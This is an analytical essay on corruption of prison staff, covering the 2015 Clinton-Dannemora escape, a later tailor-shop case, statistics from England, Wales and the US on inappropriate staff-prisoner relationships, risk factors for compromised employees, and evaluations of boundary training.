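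An earlier escape suggests they might have managed it. In 2003, Timothy Vail and Timothy Morgan, also convicted murderers, broke through the ceiling of their cell at Elmira, another maximum-security prison in New York. Fox News reported that union officials thought the men had used a sledgehammer stolen from a construction project inside the building. According to Police Magazine (2003), staff last saw them at 10:30 p.m. and didn't notice they were gone until 6:30 the next morning. Leahy Scott considered the two escapes similar and thought the department should have learned from the first.

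The counts therefore look like the most important failure. If officers had done them honestly, they would very probably have stopped this escape whatever Mitchell did. Honesty on Mitchell's part would have made it slower and less likely. Counts also don't require anyone to work out who is manipulating whom, because the officer only has to check whether a living man is in the bed.

But a count protects against very little besides escape. It would not have ended Mitchell's relationship with Matt, and a prisoner with hacksaw blades can hurt people without leaving his cell. The gate search and the supervision of the shop mattered more for those dangers. It is also a little artificial to imagine fixing only one check, because the same assumption weakened them all. Nobody had ever escaped from the maximum-security section, so the staff assumed that nobody would. A prison that did its counts honestly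 would probably have searched bags as well.

### Another relationship in the tailor shop

The department started making changes within weeks. Holden (2015), in *New Warden and Increased Security after Prison Escape in New York*, lists a new superintendent, more cell searches and security gates in the tunnels. Later changes included cameras, sensors on the catwalks and clear bags for employees' belongings. Officers also got body-heat detectors, which should let them confirm that a prisoner is in his cell without waking him. NY State of Politics (2025) reported that the upgrades at Clinton cost more than $500,000.

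In 2017, Denise Prell, a civilian supervisor in the same prison's tailor shop, began a relationship with a prisoner serving a sentence for manslaughter. She had held the job for about two years, so the prison probably hired her after the escape. According to BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018), the two kissed and exchanged love letters between May and September. Prell smuggled in beef jerky, candy and cash, and used a false name and a prepaid phone to avoid discovery. The department had chosen her to advise the actress playing Mitchell in a television series about the escape.

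This time an officer saw her behaving strangely and reported it. The department, the state police, the Inspector General and the district attorney investigated together, and police arrested her (Adirondack Daily Enterprise, *Prison tailor shop super (no, not that one) pleads guilty for kiss*, 2018). The judge reduced the one felony charge, over a $100 bill, because he had seen no evidence that the money could have endangered the prison. She then pleaded guilty to 25 misdemeanours.

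Her lawyer said the probation department had recommended no jail time. The judge gave her a year anyway and reminded her what the community had gone through in 2015, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Prison tailor shop supervisor (the other one) gets jail time* (2018).

Officials responded better to the report about Prell than to the earlier one about Mitchell. People had noticed Mitchell too, and an allegation about her had reached the department, but officials let it drop. Four agencies took up the report about Prell. This doesn't prove that the reforms worked, because although new procedures may explain the difference, everyone in Dannemora may simply have remembered Mitchell. The reforms did not prevent Prell's relationship, which lasted about four months. Candy and cash still got through the gate, though as far as anyone established, she hadn't brought in any tools.

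The Prell case prompted Leahy Scott to make surprise inspections of four state prisons, including Clinton. BTPM's account of her 2018 report describes officers sleeping on duty and failing to check on prisoners properly. At Clinton and one other prison, inspectors found blankets, mattresses, alarm clocks and a hammock. The department suspended seven officers without pay. Leahy Scott commended the cameras, heat detection and more thorough cell inspections introduced since 2015, though heat detectors only help if the officers using them are awake. She also recommended more cameras, better visibility in the tailor shops and more training for civilians on manipulation, and the department agreed.

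The evidence for the reforms consists of a crude before-and-after comparison and the Inspector General's opinion. Inspectors found that staff in at least some places still neglected to check on prisoners at all, one of the worst habits of 2015. They could not establish whether this had become rarer, because nobody had made comparable surprise inspections before the escape. Counting escapes wouldn't show whether the reforms worked either. If Clinton's old rate was about one such escape in 150 years, the chance of a decade without one would be roughly 94% even if nothing had changed.

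Officials were fairly cautious at the tenth anniversary in 2025. Anthony Annucci, who had run the department during the escape, told NY State of Politics that detailed policies weren't enough without rigorous checks on whether staff followed them. In the Story of the Day interview, Lang said that the new training and security measures had improved the system, but that a system of its size could not guard against every possibility.

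Lang's interviewer pointed out that staff still did not have to go through a metal detector or body scanner to enter work, and that scanning everyone might take a long time. Lang replied that officers now strictly enforced the rules on what employees could bring in, including the ban on raw meat. Earlier that year, officers across the state had gone on strike for three weeks, partly over staff shortages, which Mitchell's supervisor had also given as the reason for keeping her in the tailor shop.

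## Estimating how often staff are compromised

It is hard to estimate how many prison staff are compromised because the employee and the prisoner usually both want to keep the relationship secret. If Richard Matt and David Sweat had not escaped, Gene Palmer would probably have retired with a clean record, and Joyce Mitchell's file would have held one allegation that officials let drop, so neither would have been counted as compromised.

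The four main ways to estimate how many staff are compromised are to count disciplinary and criminal cases, survey staff, survey prisoners, or have police make an estimate from intelligence, meaning tips, phone records and other information that nobody has tested at a hearing. The results can differ more than tenfold, partly because the methods measure different things.

### Disciplinary and criminal cases

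A proven disciplinary case is good evidence of misconduct, but a count of such cases leaves out misconduct that was never detected or proven. Some of the most detailed figures come from England and Wales. The newest are in the Ministry of Justice's *Prison Officers* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question. They cover inappropriate relationships between prisoners or former prisoners and officers in pay bands 3 to 5, which run from ordinary prison officers up to custodial managers.

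| Officers in bands 3 to 5 | 2019/20 | 2022/23 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 40 | 39 | 42 |
| Penalised | 12 | 17 | 23 |
| Recommended for dismissal | 8 | 12 | withheld |

According to the *HM Prison and Probation Service annual staff equalities report* (2025) from HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), which runs the public prisons, 7,296 of these officers are women. They make up 30.7% of the total, which implies about 23,800 officers. So in 2024/25, about 18 in 10,000 officers faced an investigation over a relationship and about 10 in 10,000 received a penalty. Dismissal is rarer still, with 12 of 22,834 officers (about 5 in 10,000) recommended for it in 2022/23, according to an earlier answer from the Ministry of Justice.

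Other published numbers differ. One set of freedom-of-information replies shows investigations rising from 43 in 2019/20 to 49 in 2023/24. Those replies also counted operational support grades, who do jobs such as checking people and vehicles at the gate, and this probably explains most of the difference.

The Independent's *Huge increase in prison officers investigated for relationships with inmates* reported a much steeper rise, from 51 in 2020 to 144 in 2024. The threefold gap is too large to be explained by the newspaper's use of calendar years and the ministry's use of years that start in April. More likely, the figures come from different records. Martin (2025), in *Naive officer recruits taken advantage of by jail kingpins*, described the 144 as part of a surge in corruption investigations, with outcomes that ranged from transfers to criminal charges. The ministry took its figures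 from personnel records and counted only investigations that ended within the year. This explanation is a guess, but it would fit the timing, because the two series start close together and then separate, and in the meantime the Ministry of Justice recruited more than 100 people to its Counter Corruption Unit.

The count of relationships in the personnel records can also miss some of the worst cases, because the disciplinary data don't record the type of misconduct when the prison service dismisses an officer after a criminal conviction. According to another answer from the Ministry of Justice, the courts convicted no band 3 to 5 officers of misconduct in public office over a relationship with a prisoner in 2020, but convicted 15 in 2025.

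The official count of 42 may leave out some sexual relationships. The Ministry of Justice's *Prison Officers* (2023) says that dismissals over sexual relationships are recorded under a separate heading from dismissals over inappropriate ones. But according to the answer that gave the 0.05% figure, there is no central record of whether a relationship was intimate, so it is unclear whether the separate heading is used. HMPPS's staff figures also exclude private prisons.

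Totals for all kinds of misconduct are easier to find but also easy to misread. Prisoners' Advice Service's *Number of Prison and Probation Staff Dismissed for Misconduct Doubles* (2025) gives 397 dismissals of prison and probation staff in 2024, up from 181 in 2022. City AM's *Ministry of Justice sacks 849 staff over misconduct in three years* gives the same two numbers, but for the whole ministry, including the courts and the Legal Aid Agency, and dates the 181 to 2021. Whichever account is right, most of the dismissals may have had nothing to do with relationships. HMPPS investigated 6.9 of every 100 band 3 to 5 officers for misconduct of any kind in 2024/25, and only about one in forty of the officers investigated was under investigation for a relationship.

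The American federal figures need the same care. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined eleven years of misconduct data from federal prisons in *Bureau of Prisons* (2025). Allegations rose from 7,658 in fiscal year 2014 to 14,907 in 2024, in a workforce of just over 35,000. The 2024 total is more than four allegations for every ten employees, but one employee can attract many allegations, and the most common types were unprofessional conduct and failure to follow policy. Ignoring a supervisor's instructions was also a frequent allegation, and it often meant refusing compulsory overtime.

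Allegations that an employee appeared to have an inappropriate relationship with a prisoner were also frequent, though not among the ten most common types. The tenth most common, verbal abuse of prisoners, had 3,079 allegations over the eleven years, so apparent relationships averaged fewer than 280 allegations a year, or about 8 per 1,000 employees. This upper limit includes allegations that investigators may never have confirmed.

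GAO also found reasons to think that misconduct goes unreported. At the three prison complexes its staff visited, posters and handbooks told prisoners how to report sexual misconduct by employees but did not mention bribery or weapons, so prisoners there may be more likely to report an officer for sex than for smuggling. The Bureau of Prisons is also slow to resolve cases. In February 2025 it had 12,153 open misconduct cases, and about 37% had been open for three years or longer, so a count of proven cases is a poor measure of misconduct in the past year.

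Officials sometimes treat proven cases as if they were all the cases. *Inquiry finds incidents of inmate-staff relationships are rare* (NSW Department of Communities and Justice, 2019) bases its headline on 14 substantiated cases of physical intimacy in New South Wales over a decade, about 0.02% of employees a year. Physical intimacy may well be rare there, but the count includes only cases that investigators could prove, and a prison system that hardly investigated would have an even lower count.

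### Asking staff and prisoners

Surveys can reach staff who were never caught. Researchers in Texas have asked prison employees about their own misconduct and their colleagues'. They have mostly used the answers to look for factors linked to misconduct, such as job stress, so the surveys are less useful for estimating a national rate.

Staff surveys can undercount or overcount compromised employees. An employee who is smuggling phones has a strong reason to lie or throw the form away, even if the researcher promises anonymity, and an employee the prison has already dismissed doesn't receive a form. But a survey that includes small favours may count someone who once shared a sandwich with a prisoner, so its total could be very high yet of little use to a governor assessing security.

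Prisoners may know about relationships that managers have missed. In *Crossing the Line*, Dial and Worley (2008) surveyed male prisoners in a southern US prison system and divided them into those who reported no relationship with staff and "boundary violators". The two groups differed significantly in their attitudes to female officers and their behaviour around them. This comparison is more useful for deciding which behaviour to watch for than for estimating how many staff are compromised. The results also depend on what prisoners were willing to admit, and some may have boasted.

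In a 2011–12 national survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2.4% of state and federal prisoners reported sexual misconduct by staff in the previous 12 months, or since they arrived if that was more recent. The survey counted all sexual contact with staff as misconduct, even when the prisoner described it as willing.

That 2.4% is a share of prisoners and is weak evidence of the share of staff involved. Suppose that 24 of a prison's 1,000 prisoners truthfully report sexual contact with an employee. They may be describing 24 different employees, or three employees with eight victims each. To distinguish a prison with many compromised staff from one with a few persistent abusers, researchers also need to ask about the employee. Such questions make it harder to keep the answers anonymous.

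### What police intelligence suggested

A Metropolitan Police report leaked in 2006 estimated that at least 1,000 prison staff in England and Wales were corrupt and that there were more than 500 inappropriate relationships between staff and prisoners. If there were still 500 such relationships in 2024/25, the investigations of 42 officers that year would have covered about 8% of them.

This comparison is very rough. The police estimate is almost twenty years older, may have covered more kinds of staff, and counts existing relationships rather than investigations completed in a year. Estimates based on intelligence can be too high, because two informants may describe the same officer or a prisoner may invent a story about an officer he dislikes. They can also be too low, because informants know only part of what goes on. The figure of 1,000 is too uncertain to use as a baseline for measuring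 progress, but it is a reason to suspect that official counts could be far too low.

### Working back from detected cases

Dividing the number of detected cases by the share that investigators detect gives an estimate of the true number. Suppose investigators confirm 50 relationships in a year among 23,800 officers. The last column of the table shows what each detection rate would mean for a prison with 300 officers if cases were spread evenly.

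| Share detected | True cases | Share of officers | Cases in a prison with 300 officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0.4% | about 1 |
| 20% | 250 | 1.1% | about 3 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 4.2% | about 13 |

Nobody has measured the detection rate, so any of these rows could be right. But even at 50% detection, a prison of that size has roughly a 70% chance of at least one relationship during the year, so its governor should plan as though one of her officers is compromised and she doesn't know which.

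By the same arithmetic, a rising count may be good news. Suppose there are 1,000 true cases one year and investigators detect 5% of them, or 50. The next year the prison service doubles its detection rate to 10%, and partly as a result the number of true cases falls to 800. Investigators now find 80, so the count has risen by 60% even though true cases have fallen by a fifth.

The Ministry of Justice gives much the same explanation for England and Wales, saying it is catching more of the staff who break the rules. Bureau of Prisons officials told GAO that encouraging people to report may have contributed to the American rise, along with allegations that followed a sexual abuse scandal at one prison. Both explanations are plausible but convenient for the people giving them. Experts cited by The Independent instead blamed the recruitment of inexperienced staff, which would mean that misconduct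 itself had increased. The published counts can't settle whether misconduct increased or more of it was reported and caught.

Falling counts are just as hard to interpret. The prison service in England and Wales disbanded its corruption prevention unit in 2011 to save money. By 2017/18 managers were recommending only three officers a year for dismissal over relationships with prisoners, and the next year they recommended 11. The number of relationships probably didn't almost quadruple in a year, although with numbers this small some of the change may be chance.

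A prison service could estimate its detection rate by comparing the cases found by two separate methods. Suppose that phone monitoring uncovers 40 relationships, colleagues report 30, and 12 are on both lists. Phone monitoring therefore caught 12 of the 30 that colleagues reported, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all relationships, there were 100 in total (40 divided by 0.4). Together, the two lists contain 58 different relationships, so 42 went undetected.

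Biologists estimate animal populations this way, and the method works only if the two lists are independent. If investigators start monitoring an officer's calls because a colleague reported him, the lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. Some couples may also avoid both phones and colleagues, which would lower the estimate further. The result is still more informative than 58 alone, and to calculate it a prison service only has to record how each case was first discovered.

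### Who exploited whom

These figures usually combine relationships in which a prisoner groomed an officer with those in which an officer preyed on a prisoner. Part of the rise in American allegations came from a scandal at Dublin, a federal women's prison in California, where prosecutors charged ten employees, including the former warden, with sexually abusing prisoners. The rise therefore doesn't show how much more manipulative prisoners have become, because some of the prisoners involved were victims.

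openDemocracy describes a British case of abuse. Iain Cocks worked at New Hall, a women's prison in Yorkshire, where he had a relationship with one prisoner and sexually assaulted another. A court jailed him for four years in 2018. Vanessa Frake, a former prison governor, told the same outlet that such relationships are an abuse of power whether the officer is a man or a woman.

Officials can be too quick to blame the prisoner. The Ministry of Justice's *Prison Officers* (2024) responds to a question about how many officers the department had dismissed for intimate relationships with young people in custody. The minister, Edward Argar, replied that the prison service had zero tolerance for such relationships and that staff corruption was often the result of "conditioning and manipulation by prisoners". That may be true of corruption in general, but it was a poor thing to say about adults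 who had relationships with young people in their charge. Employees facing dismissal also have a motive to claim that they were manipulated.

Prisoners don't necessarily report sexual behaviour that staff initiate. In *Why do prison staff keep having sex with inmates?*, Shipley remembers a young woman officer at Wandsworth prison in 2020 who asked prisoners about pornography and touched their arms and chests. As far as he knew, she went no further. None of the prisoners reported her, and he thought she was in many ways one of the better officers. The official figures would omit both her behaviour and any prisoner's attempt to take advantage of it.

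Still, the critics' point about power doesn't show that prisoners never manipulate staff. Kerri Pegg, a former governor of Kirkham prison, had a relationship with Anthony Saunderson, a drug gang boss serving 35 years. According to Martin, she approved his temporary release and accepted a £12,000 Mercedes that he had paid for with amphetamines. He gained a great deal from her even though she held enormous power over him. The law holds the employee responsible, which is right for deciding whom to punish, but to prevent the next case a prison also needs to know who started the relationship and what each person gained.

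The 2011–12 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey is one attempt to separate the cases. About 1.5% of prisoners reported unwilling sexual contact with staff, which included contact under pressure or in return for favours, 1.4% reported willing contact, and some reported both. A prisoner who described the contact as willing may have been lonely, in love, afraid of losing privileges or carrying out a plan to get a phone. The survey suggests that coercion by staff was at least as common as apparently willing contact, but it can't show how much of the willing contact was manipulation.

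Case records could better show who exploited whom if investigators noted who made the first personal approach, what each party received, whether either threatened the other, and what power the employee had over that prisoner's release, discipline or privileges. Investigators could also look for names that recur across cases. An employee who has had relationships with four prisoners is more likely to be a predator, and a prisoner who has had them with four employees is more likely to be a manipulator. Nobody appears to have tested such a system, and it would need an option for cases where the two people exploited each other.

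Investigators should rely on messages, payments and dates for these entries wherever they can. An employee gains by claiming that the prisoner manipulated her, and a prisoner may gain by claiming that she coerced him. If the evidence doesn't settle whether he manipulated her or she coerced him, investigators should record the answer as unknown, because a guess will look like a fact once somebody adds it to a national total.

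## Which employees are most vulnerable, and what selection can do

Researchers have looked for characteristics that compromised prison employees share, hoping to help prisons avoid hiring such people or support them better. They have found several, but most are only weakly linked to misconduct, and some are features of the job more than of the person.

### The Texas personnel files

The most detailed study is still Marquart, Barnhill and Balshaw-Biddle (2001), which also supplied the usual definition of a boundary violation. They interviewed 12 supervisors and read the personnel files of 508 Texas prison security staff disciplined between 1995 and 1998 under Rule 42, which forbids personal relationships with prisoners or their families that could endanger security. The figure of 508 appears in their abstract and in a review of the evidence on sexual boundary violations by Evans, Smyth and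 Worthington (2025), *What aspects of staff, prisoner and systemic attributes…*. Faulkner and Regehr (2011), in *Sexual Boundary Violations Committed by Female Forensic Workers*, give 549 without explaining the difference, so 508 is the safer figure.

Marquart and colleagues compared employees who had broken the rule with other employees. The rule-breakers were significantly more likely to be women, to be "Anglo" (in Texas, white and not Hispanic), to have a high-school equivalency certificate instead of a diploma, and to have no military experience. According to Faulkner and Regehr, they had also scored lower when they applied for the job.

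The study sorted the cases into four situations. Faulkner and Regehr report each situation's share of the sexual acts and of the dual relationships, in which the employee is also the prisoner's friend, partner or business associate.

| Situation | Dual relationships | Sexual acts |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue: the employee wants to save the prisoner | 1% | 2% |
| Naivety: the employee doesn't see where the line is | 16% | 2% |
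| Lovesickness: the employee sees the prisoner as a partner or soulmate | 75% | 60% |
| Predation: the employee exploits the prisoner for sex | 7% | 36% |

Few of these employees were rescuers, although practitioners say that prisoners look for kind employees. Lovesickness is by far the largest category, but it includes both employees whom a prisoner manipulated and employees who fell in love unprompted, so 75% is not the share whom prisoners had groomed. More than a third of the sexual cases were predation, mostly by men, and choosing staff only for their resistance to manipulation would not prevent those cases.

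Most of the violations happened within 36 months of hiring. Whether this is strong evidence that inexperience is dangerous depends on how many of the staff were new. Suppose that a quarter of a prison's officers leave every year, whatever their experience, and the prison replaces them. In the long run, 58% of its officers will have less than three years' service (1 − 0.75³). Most violations would then come from newer officers even if experience made no difference. Officers who are caught early also lose their jobs, so the veterans are partly selected for not having been caught.

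English and Welsh records show a similar pattern and have the same weakness. The Counter Corruption Unit's files include 25 closed cases in which a court convicted an employee who had sexual contact with an offender. The files give the length of service for only 12 of these employees. Ten had worked in the service for three years or less, and the other two for seven and 17 years.

Long service does not guarantee that an employee will resist manipulation. Gene Palmer had worked as an officer for 28 years, and Vicky White, the trusted assistant director of an Alabama jail who helped a murder suspect escape in 2022, fitted no risk profile.

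### Why most recorded cases involve women

In Texas, women committed 80% of the nonsexual dual relationships and 60% of the sexual violations. In the 25 English and Welsh cases, 21 of the employees were women, although women make up about 31% of prison officers and their immediate managers. These figures would look much like this even if women were no easier to manipulate than men, though some managers will conclude that they are easier to manipulate.

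A hypothetical men's prison has 200 male and 100 female officers. Of each sex, 95% are attracted only to the other sex and 5% only to their own, and all officers are equally likely to start an affair with a prisoner they could be attracted to. Then 95 women and ten men are at risk, so women would have about 90% of the affairs despite being a third of the staff. In women's prisons, it is mostly male officers who are at risk. All four men in the English and Welsh files had been involved with female prisoners.

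Differences in detection and labelling probably widen the gap. Homophobia in men's prisons gives a male officer and a male prisoner an extra reason to hide an affair. Favours between men may also look like ordinary prison work. Faulkner and Regehr suggest that male officers can trade favours effectively to keep order, but that the same exchange between a female officer and a male prisoner means something different to both of them. Palmer, a male officer, traded favours with Richard Matt and David Sweat and accepted Matt's paintings. If a woman had accepted them, her colleagues would probably have talked.

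The labels in the files also deserve some suspicion, because whoever classifies a case may call a woman lovesick and a man a predator for fairly similar conduct. Five of the women in the English and Welsh files said they had fallen in love. That may well be true, but it is also a more sympathetic explanation than most.

The other reading is that women working in men's prisons really are at greater risk, for reasons that have little to do with character. Faulkner and Regehr review research in which women officers described male colleagues and managers harassing them, sometimes in front of prisoners, and male officers taking over from them during confrontations. A woman treated this way by other staff may find that prisoners are the only people at work who are pleasant to her, and a prisoner looking for someone to exploit will notice this.

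Prisoners also choose whom to approach. According to an affidavit in a Baltimore jail case, quoted by Business Insider, a gang had told recruits to target women officers with "low self-esteem, insecurities, and certain physical attributes". If prisoners approach women more often, more women will appear in the files even if they refuse as reliably as men do.

Both readings could be true, and nobody seems to have measured how much each explains. Neither makes an officer's sex a useful basis for suspicion. Even if all 42 officers investigated over relationships in England and Wales in 2024/25 had been women, they would have been fewer than six in every thousand women officers.

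The remedies proposed in the studies Kelly and Potter reviewed included limits on posting staff to guard the opposite sex. A complete ban would presumably prevent many affairs, but prisons would lose most of their women officers, and the ban would not have stopped Palmer from handing over the pliers. A partial ban might make things worse for the women who remained by leaving them more isolated.

### Trouble at home and resentment at work

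Personal crises appear often in accounts of compromised staff. Evans and colleagues list separation, bereavement, domestic violence, children leaving home and boredom. Most of these come from the Texas study alone, which they considered methodologically strong, but they questioned how much weight to give its findings on this point. A disciplined officer's file may well mention a divorce, but many officers get divorced and never break a rule. The English and Welsh files describe only six of the 25 employees as vulnerable because of mental health, marriage or other personal difficulties, though some of the files contain little detail.

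Worley and Cheeseman's *Guards as embezzlers* (2006) concerns "nonshareable problems", such as a debt or a failing marriage that someone feels unable to tell anybody about. The idea comes from older research on people who steal from their employers, and it suggests that the secrecy may matter as much as the trouble. The kitchen supervisor in Elliott's account confided in Larry about his problems at home. Another supervisor with the same problems but a sympathetic manager to talk to might have been safe.

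Working conditions may matter too. *The Economics of "Crossing Over"* (Worley and Worley, 2016) concludes that poor pay, a lack of family support and a belief that colleagues are committing violations lead some officers to lose pride in their work, which draws them closer to prisoners. This is plausible, but the belief about colleagues could come after an officer's own violation, since an officer who has already crossed the line has good reason to believe, or at least to say, that everybody does it.

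The same difficulty affects research on fairness. In *Misconduct Within the "Four Walls"*, Boateng and Hsieh (2019) surveyed 169 officers at five prisons in Ghana. Officers who thought their organisation distributed rewards fairly had lower odds of receiving misconduct complaints, as did those who rated their dealings within it more highly. The survey found no such link for the third kind of fairness it covered. An officer who has just received a complaint is likely to think less of his managers, which could explain the links the survey did find. The complaints also concerned misconduct in general, so the result may not apply to relationships with prisoners.

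For *Prison Staff Wrongdoing*, Frow-Jones (2024) surveyed and interviewed staff at two men's prisons in England and found that they felt undervalued by managers and society. She divides staff who do wrong into predatory, disillusioned and unintentional offenders. The division is useful because the three need different treatment. Better pay or a kinder manager might keep someone from becoming disillusioned but would hardly deter a predator, and unintentional offenders may not know they have done anything wrong. Frow-Jones relied largely on what staff believed made their colleagues vulnerable, and she did not follow people over time to see who went wrong.

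### The person and the post

Joyce Mitchell and Denise Prell held the same civilian job at Clinton, and both had relationships with prisoners there. A manager who screened applicants for Mitchell's personality traits could still have hired Prell. If the danger comes mainly from the job, replacing the employee exposes someone else to the same danger.

The distinction between risks that come from the employee and risks that come from the post matters for every factor so far. An employee who has recently divorced carries that risk into any job. Working long hours alone with the same few prisoners is a risk of the post, and it ends when she changes jobs. Inexperience involves both kinds of risk, because a new officer may lack judgement and may also get the shifts and wings that nobody else wants.

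Several studies in the review by Evans and colleagues found that sexual contact was more likely where supervisors were absent, or that prisoners with a romantic interest in staff tended to hold trusted jobs that let them move around. Faulkner and Regehr cite Dial and Worley's survey of male prisoners, in which those who had served more than six years and those in minimum security reported more boundary violations. Some may have been boasting, since 26% claimed to have had sex with a female officer, but boasting alone would not obviously explain the difference between security levels.

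The evidence that civilian jobs are especially risky is weaker than the Clinton cases suggest. McIlwain, who studied non-custodial staff in Queensland, argued that the nature of their work can make it harder for them than for officers to maintain boundaries. The Texas files covered only security staff, so they can't be used to compare the two groups. In the English and Welsh files, 14 of the 25 employees were prison officers, close to officers' two-thirds share of the prison workforce. A teacher or workshop supervisor who spends all day with the same men may still be at high risk, but civilian status in itself doesn't seem to explain much of that risk.

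A prison service could learn more from its own staffing records. Managers should look at the workshop if different people keep getting into trouble there, and at the employee if one person gets into trouble in three different posts. The numbers at any one prison would be small, so a service would have to combine records from many prisons over several years.

### What a screen would catch

Suppose a prison service has 10,000 employees, and 1% of them, or 100, become compromised each year. Suppose also that 30% of the employees have a risk factor that triples their risk.

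The 7,000 employees without the factor each have a risk of 0.625%, and the 3,000 with it each have a risk of 1.875%. About 44 employees without the factor and 56 with it would therefore be compromised. A screen for this factor would flag 3,000 people, about 1.9% of whom are compromised, and would miss 44% of the cases.

A rarer but stronger risk factor would help in one way and hurt in another. The right-hand column shows a factor that only 5% of staff have but that multiplies the risk by ten.

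| | Held by 30%, triples the risk | Held by 5%, multiplies it by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged staff who are compromised | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| Cases among staff never flagged | 44% | 66% |

No factor described here is known to be nearly as strong as the second one, and even that one would flag 93 people wrongly for every 7 it flagged correctly.

How a manager should respond to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the service refused to hire anybody with the first factor and filled all 3,000 places with people who don't have it, the new employees would account for about 19 cases a year instead of 56, and the total would fall from 100 to about 63. But the service would turn away about 80 people for each case it prevented in a year. The policy also works only if the risk comes from the person rather than the post. If the flagged employees got into trouble because they had the worst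 posts, their replacements would face the same risk.

A response that takes little effort can be worthwhile even when a trait only weakly predicts vulnerability. If a supervisor spends half an hour each month with every new officer, most of those conversations will prevent nothing, but few officers will be worse off for them.

Past conduct is probably a better guide than background to which employees are vulnerable. Faulkner and Regehr cite findings that staff who committed small breaches were more susceptible to serious ones, and that staff who committed sexual violations were more likely to have earlier disciplinary infractions. Managers can also raise a breach with the officer who committed it without treating everyone of the same age or sex as a suspect. However, someone with a clean record may just be better at hiding breaches.

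### Age limits, vetting and support

Frow-Jones recommended that HMPPS raise the minimum age for prison staff to 21, arguing that staff need maturity and life experience to deal with difficult prisoners. The English and Welsh files suggest that this would have a modest effect. They give an age range for 23 of the 25 employees, and only four were in the youngest range, 20 to 25. The limit could have excluded at most four of these 23, and probably fewer. Older recruits would also be just as inexperienced in prison work on their first day.

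She also called for better recruitment and vetting. Vetting should work best at catching applicants who are already compromised, such as those with undisclosed gang ties or those a previous employer dismissed for exploiting vulnerable people. It can do much less about problems that arise after the check, such as a marriage breaking down, and repeating the check every few years would only partly solve this.

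Higher standards also create a problem if too few people meet them. Mitchell's supervisor gave staff shortages as part of the reason for keeping her in the tailor shop. A prison that rejects more applicants and leaves the posts empty may have more employees working alone and fewer managers free to notice problems.

Support from managers and colleagues is the most promising of these proposals for the lovesick and the disillusioned, who didn't join to exploit anyone. Evans and colleagues suggest offering staff in a personal crisis extra supervision, access to well-being services and a period of less contact with prisoners. Frow-Jones wants more experienced staff on the wings and more help for managers, who she thinks are also overstretched.

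Supporting staff conflicts with screening them, though. If an officer mentions her divorce and then finds a warning on her file or loses a promotion, her colleagues will learn to hide their own troubles, and some will confide in a prisoner instead. Managers should therefore make any reduction in her contact with prisoners temporary and not hold it against her. They should also keep what she tells them out of career decisions, unless she reports an actual breach.

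These remedies all rest on researchers' opinions, supported by correlations and case files. None of the studies described here compared misconduct before and after a prison service raised its minimum age, tightened its vetting or gave its staff more support. A service planning any of these changes could introduce it at some prisons a year earlier than at others and compare the cases found in each group. It would also need to check whether the change had affected detection.

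## What training in boundaries achieves

Prisons can't hire only people who will never be manipulated, so they also train the staff they have. Staff learn how prisoners groom employees, often from practitioners' lists of steps and tactics. They learn the rules on gifts, favours and talking about their own lives, and when to report a prisoner's approach. Trainers may also give them cases to discuss. Evans and colleagues recommend teaching staff to notice warning signs in themselves and each other, such as sexualised language or a growing distance from colleagues. They also recommend teaching that sex with a prisoner is a crime even when both people think of it as consensual.

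The written rules are often too broad to settle a specific case. In England and Wales, staff must take "particular care" that their dealings with prisoners are not open to abuse or exploitation on either side. A new officer still has to work out whether she may tell a prisoner where she went on holiday. Discussing cases can help officers answer such questions.

New York's prison staff received little training on manipulation before the 2015 Dannemora escape. Cooke and colleagues report the state inquiry's finding that officers received 320 hours of coursework. Their training on manipulation was a 25-minute video, "Games Inmates Play". Civilian staff such as Joyce Mitchell received 40 hours, including a session called "GOTCHA" on how prisoners manipulate employees. Cooke and colleagues relay the criticism that this training was not thorough or sophisticated enough to help staff maintain boundaries.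 The inquiry recommended more frequent training and told managers to enforce the rules on contact between staff and prisoners more uniformly.

Longer training might have helped, but ignorance was probably not the main problem. Mitchell didn't need a course to know that she shouldn't bring in hacksaw blades. The officers' 320 hours of training also covered gate security and tool control, yet those at the gate did not search her bag.

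### What the evaluations measured

Kelly and Potter reviewed 20 studies of boundary violations published between 2001 and 2022. They found training among the recommendations for reducing violations, but also a lack of comprehensive questionnaires for measuring them. Evans and colleagues reviewed 12 American studies on the causes of sexual violations, and training appears only in the reviewers' own recommendations.

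The largest evaluation described here covers a two-hour corruption awareness session for prison staff in England and Wales, part of the £100 million Security Investment Programme to reduce crime in prisons. Kerr, Sharrock and colleagues (2024), in *Security Investment Programme (SIP) Process evaluation report*, describe a survey answered by 530 staff at 20 prisons. Only 39% of those who answered the question said they had been invited to a session. Of the roughly 165 who had attended one, 71% called it very or extremely useful.

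This measures satisfaction, and probably overstates it. The session and the survey were both voluntary, so staff who thought the subject unimportant may have skipped both. In interviews, frontline staff called training important but said it differed from meeting the problem on the job.

In *Security Investment Programme (SIP) Overview and Outcome Study*, Ramzan, Harries and colleagues (2024) reported from the same survey that 69% of staff thought they had become better at identifying corruption over the previous two years, and 62% thought they better understood how to protect themselves. They warned that staff would have learned some of this from experience anyway. The invitation figures give another reason for caution. Only 39% of staff had received an invitation, so at least three in ten thought they had become better at identifying corruption without having received one.

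The nearest thing to a measure of behaviour comes from Frow-Jones, who obtained figures for the prison service's integrity hotline, where staff can report wrongdoing. The hotline had received 200 reports or fewer a year, but it received 318 in 2022/23 and 764 in 2023/24, a jump that she attributes to a publicity campaign. Telling staff where to report may therefore have increased reporting, although reports were already rising. The totals include allegations that investigators disproved, and they don't show whether violations became rarer.

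Researchers followed staff on a related course for longer. *An Evaluation of a Pilot Multi-Professional Offender Personality Disorder (OPD) Higher Education Programme* (2021) covers three modules, each with 17 to 20 students, for people who work with offenders with personality disorders. The researchers measured students' confidence and compassion before the course, after it and six months later.

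None of these evaluations counted boundary violations, so they cannot show whether training prevents any. A study that counted them may exist, but it would have been very difficult to do.

### Why violations are hard to count

Ramzan and colleagues could not compare prisons inside and outside the programme, because it had reached all the closed men's prisons. They also had no consistent measure of how much contraband came in. Intelligence reports about staff had increased, but the researchers couldn't separate reports of corruption from reports about professional standards or conflicts of interest.

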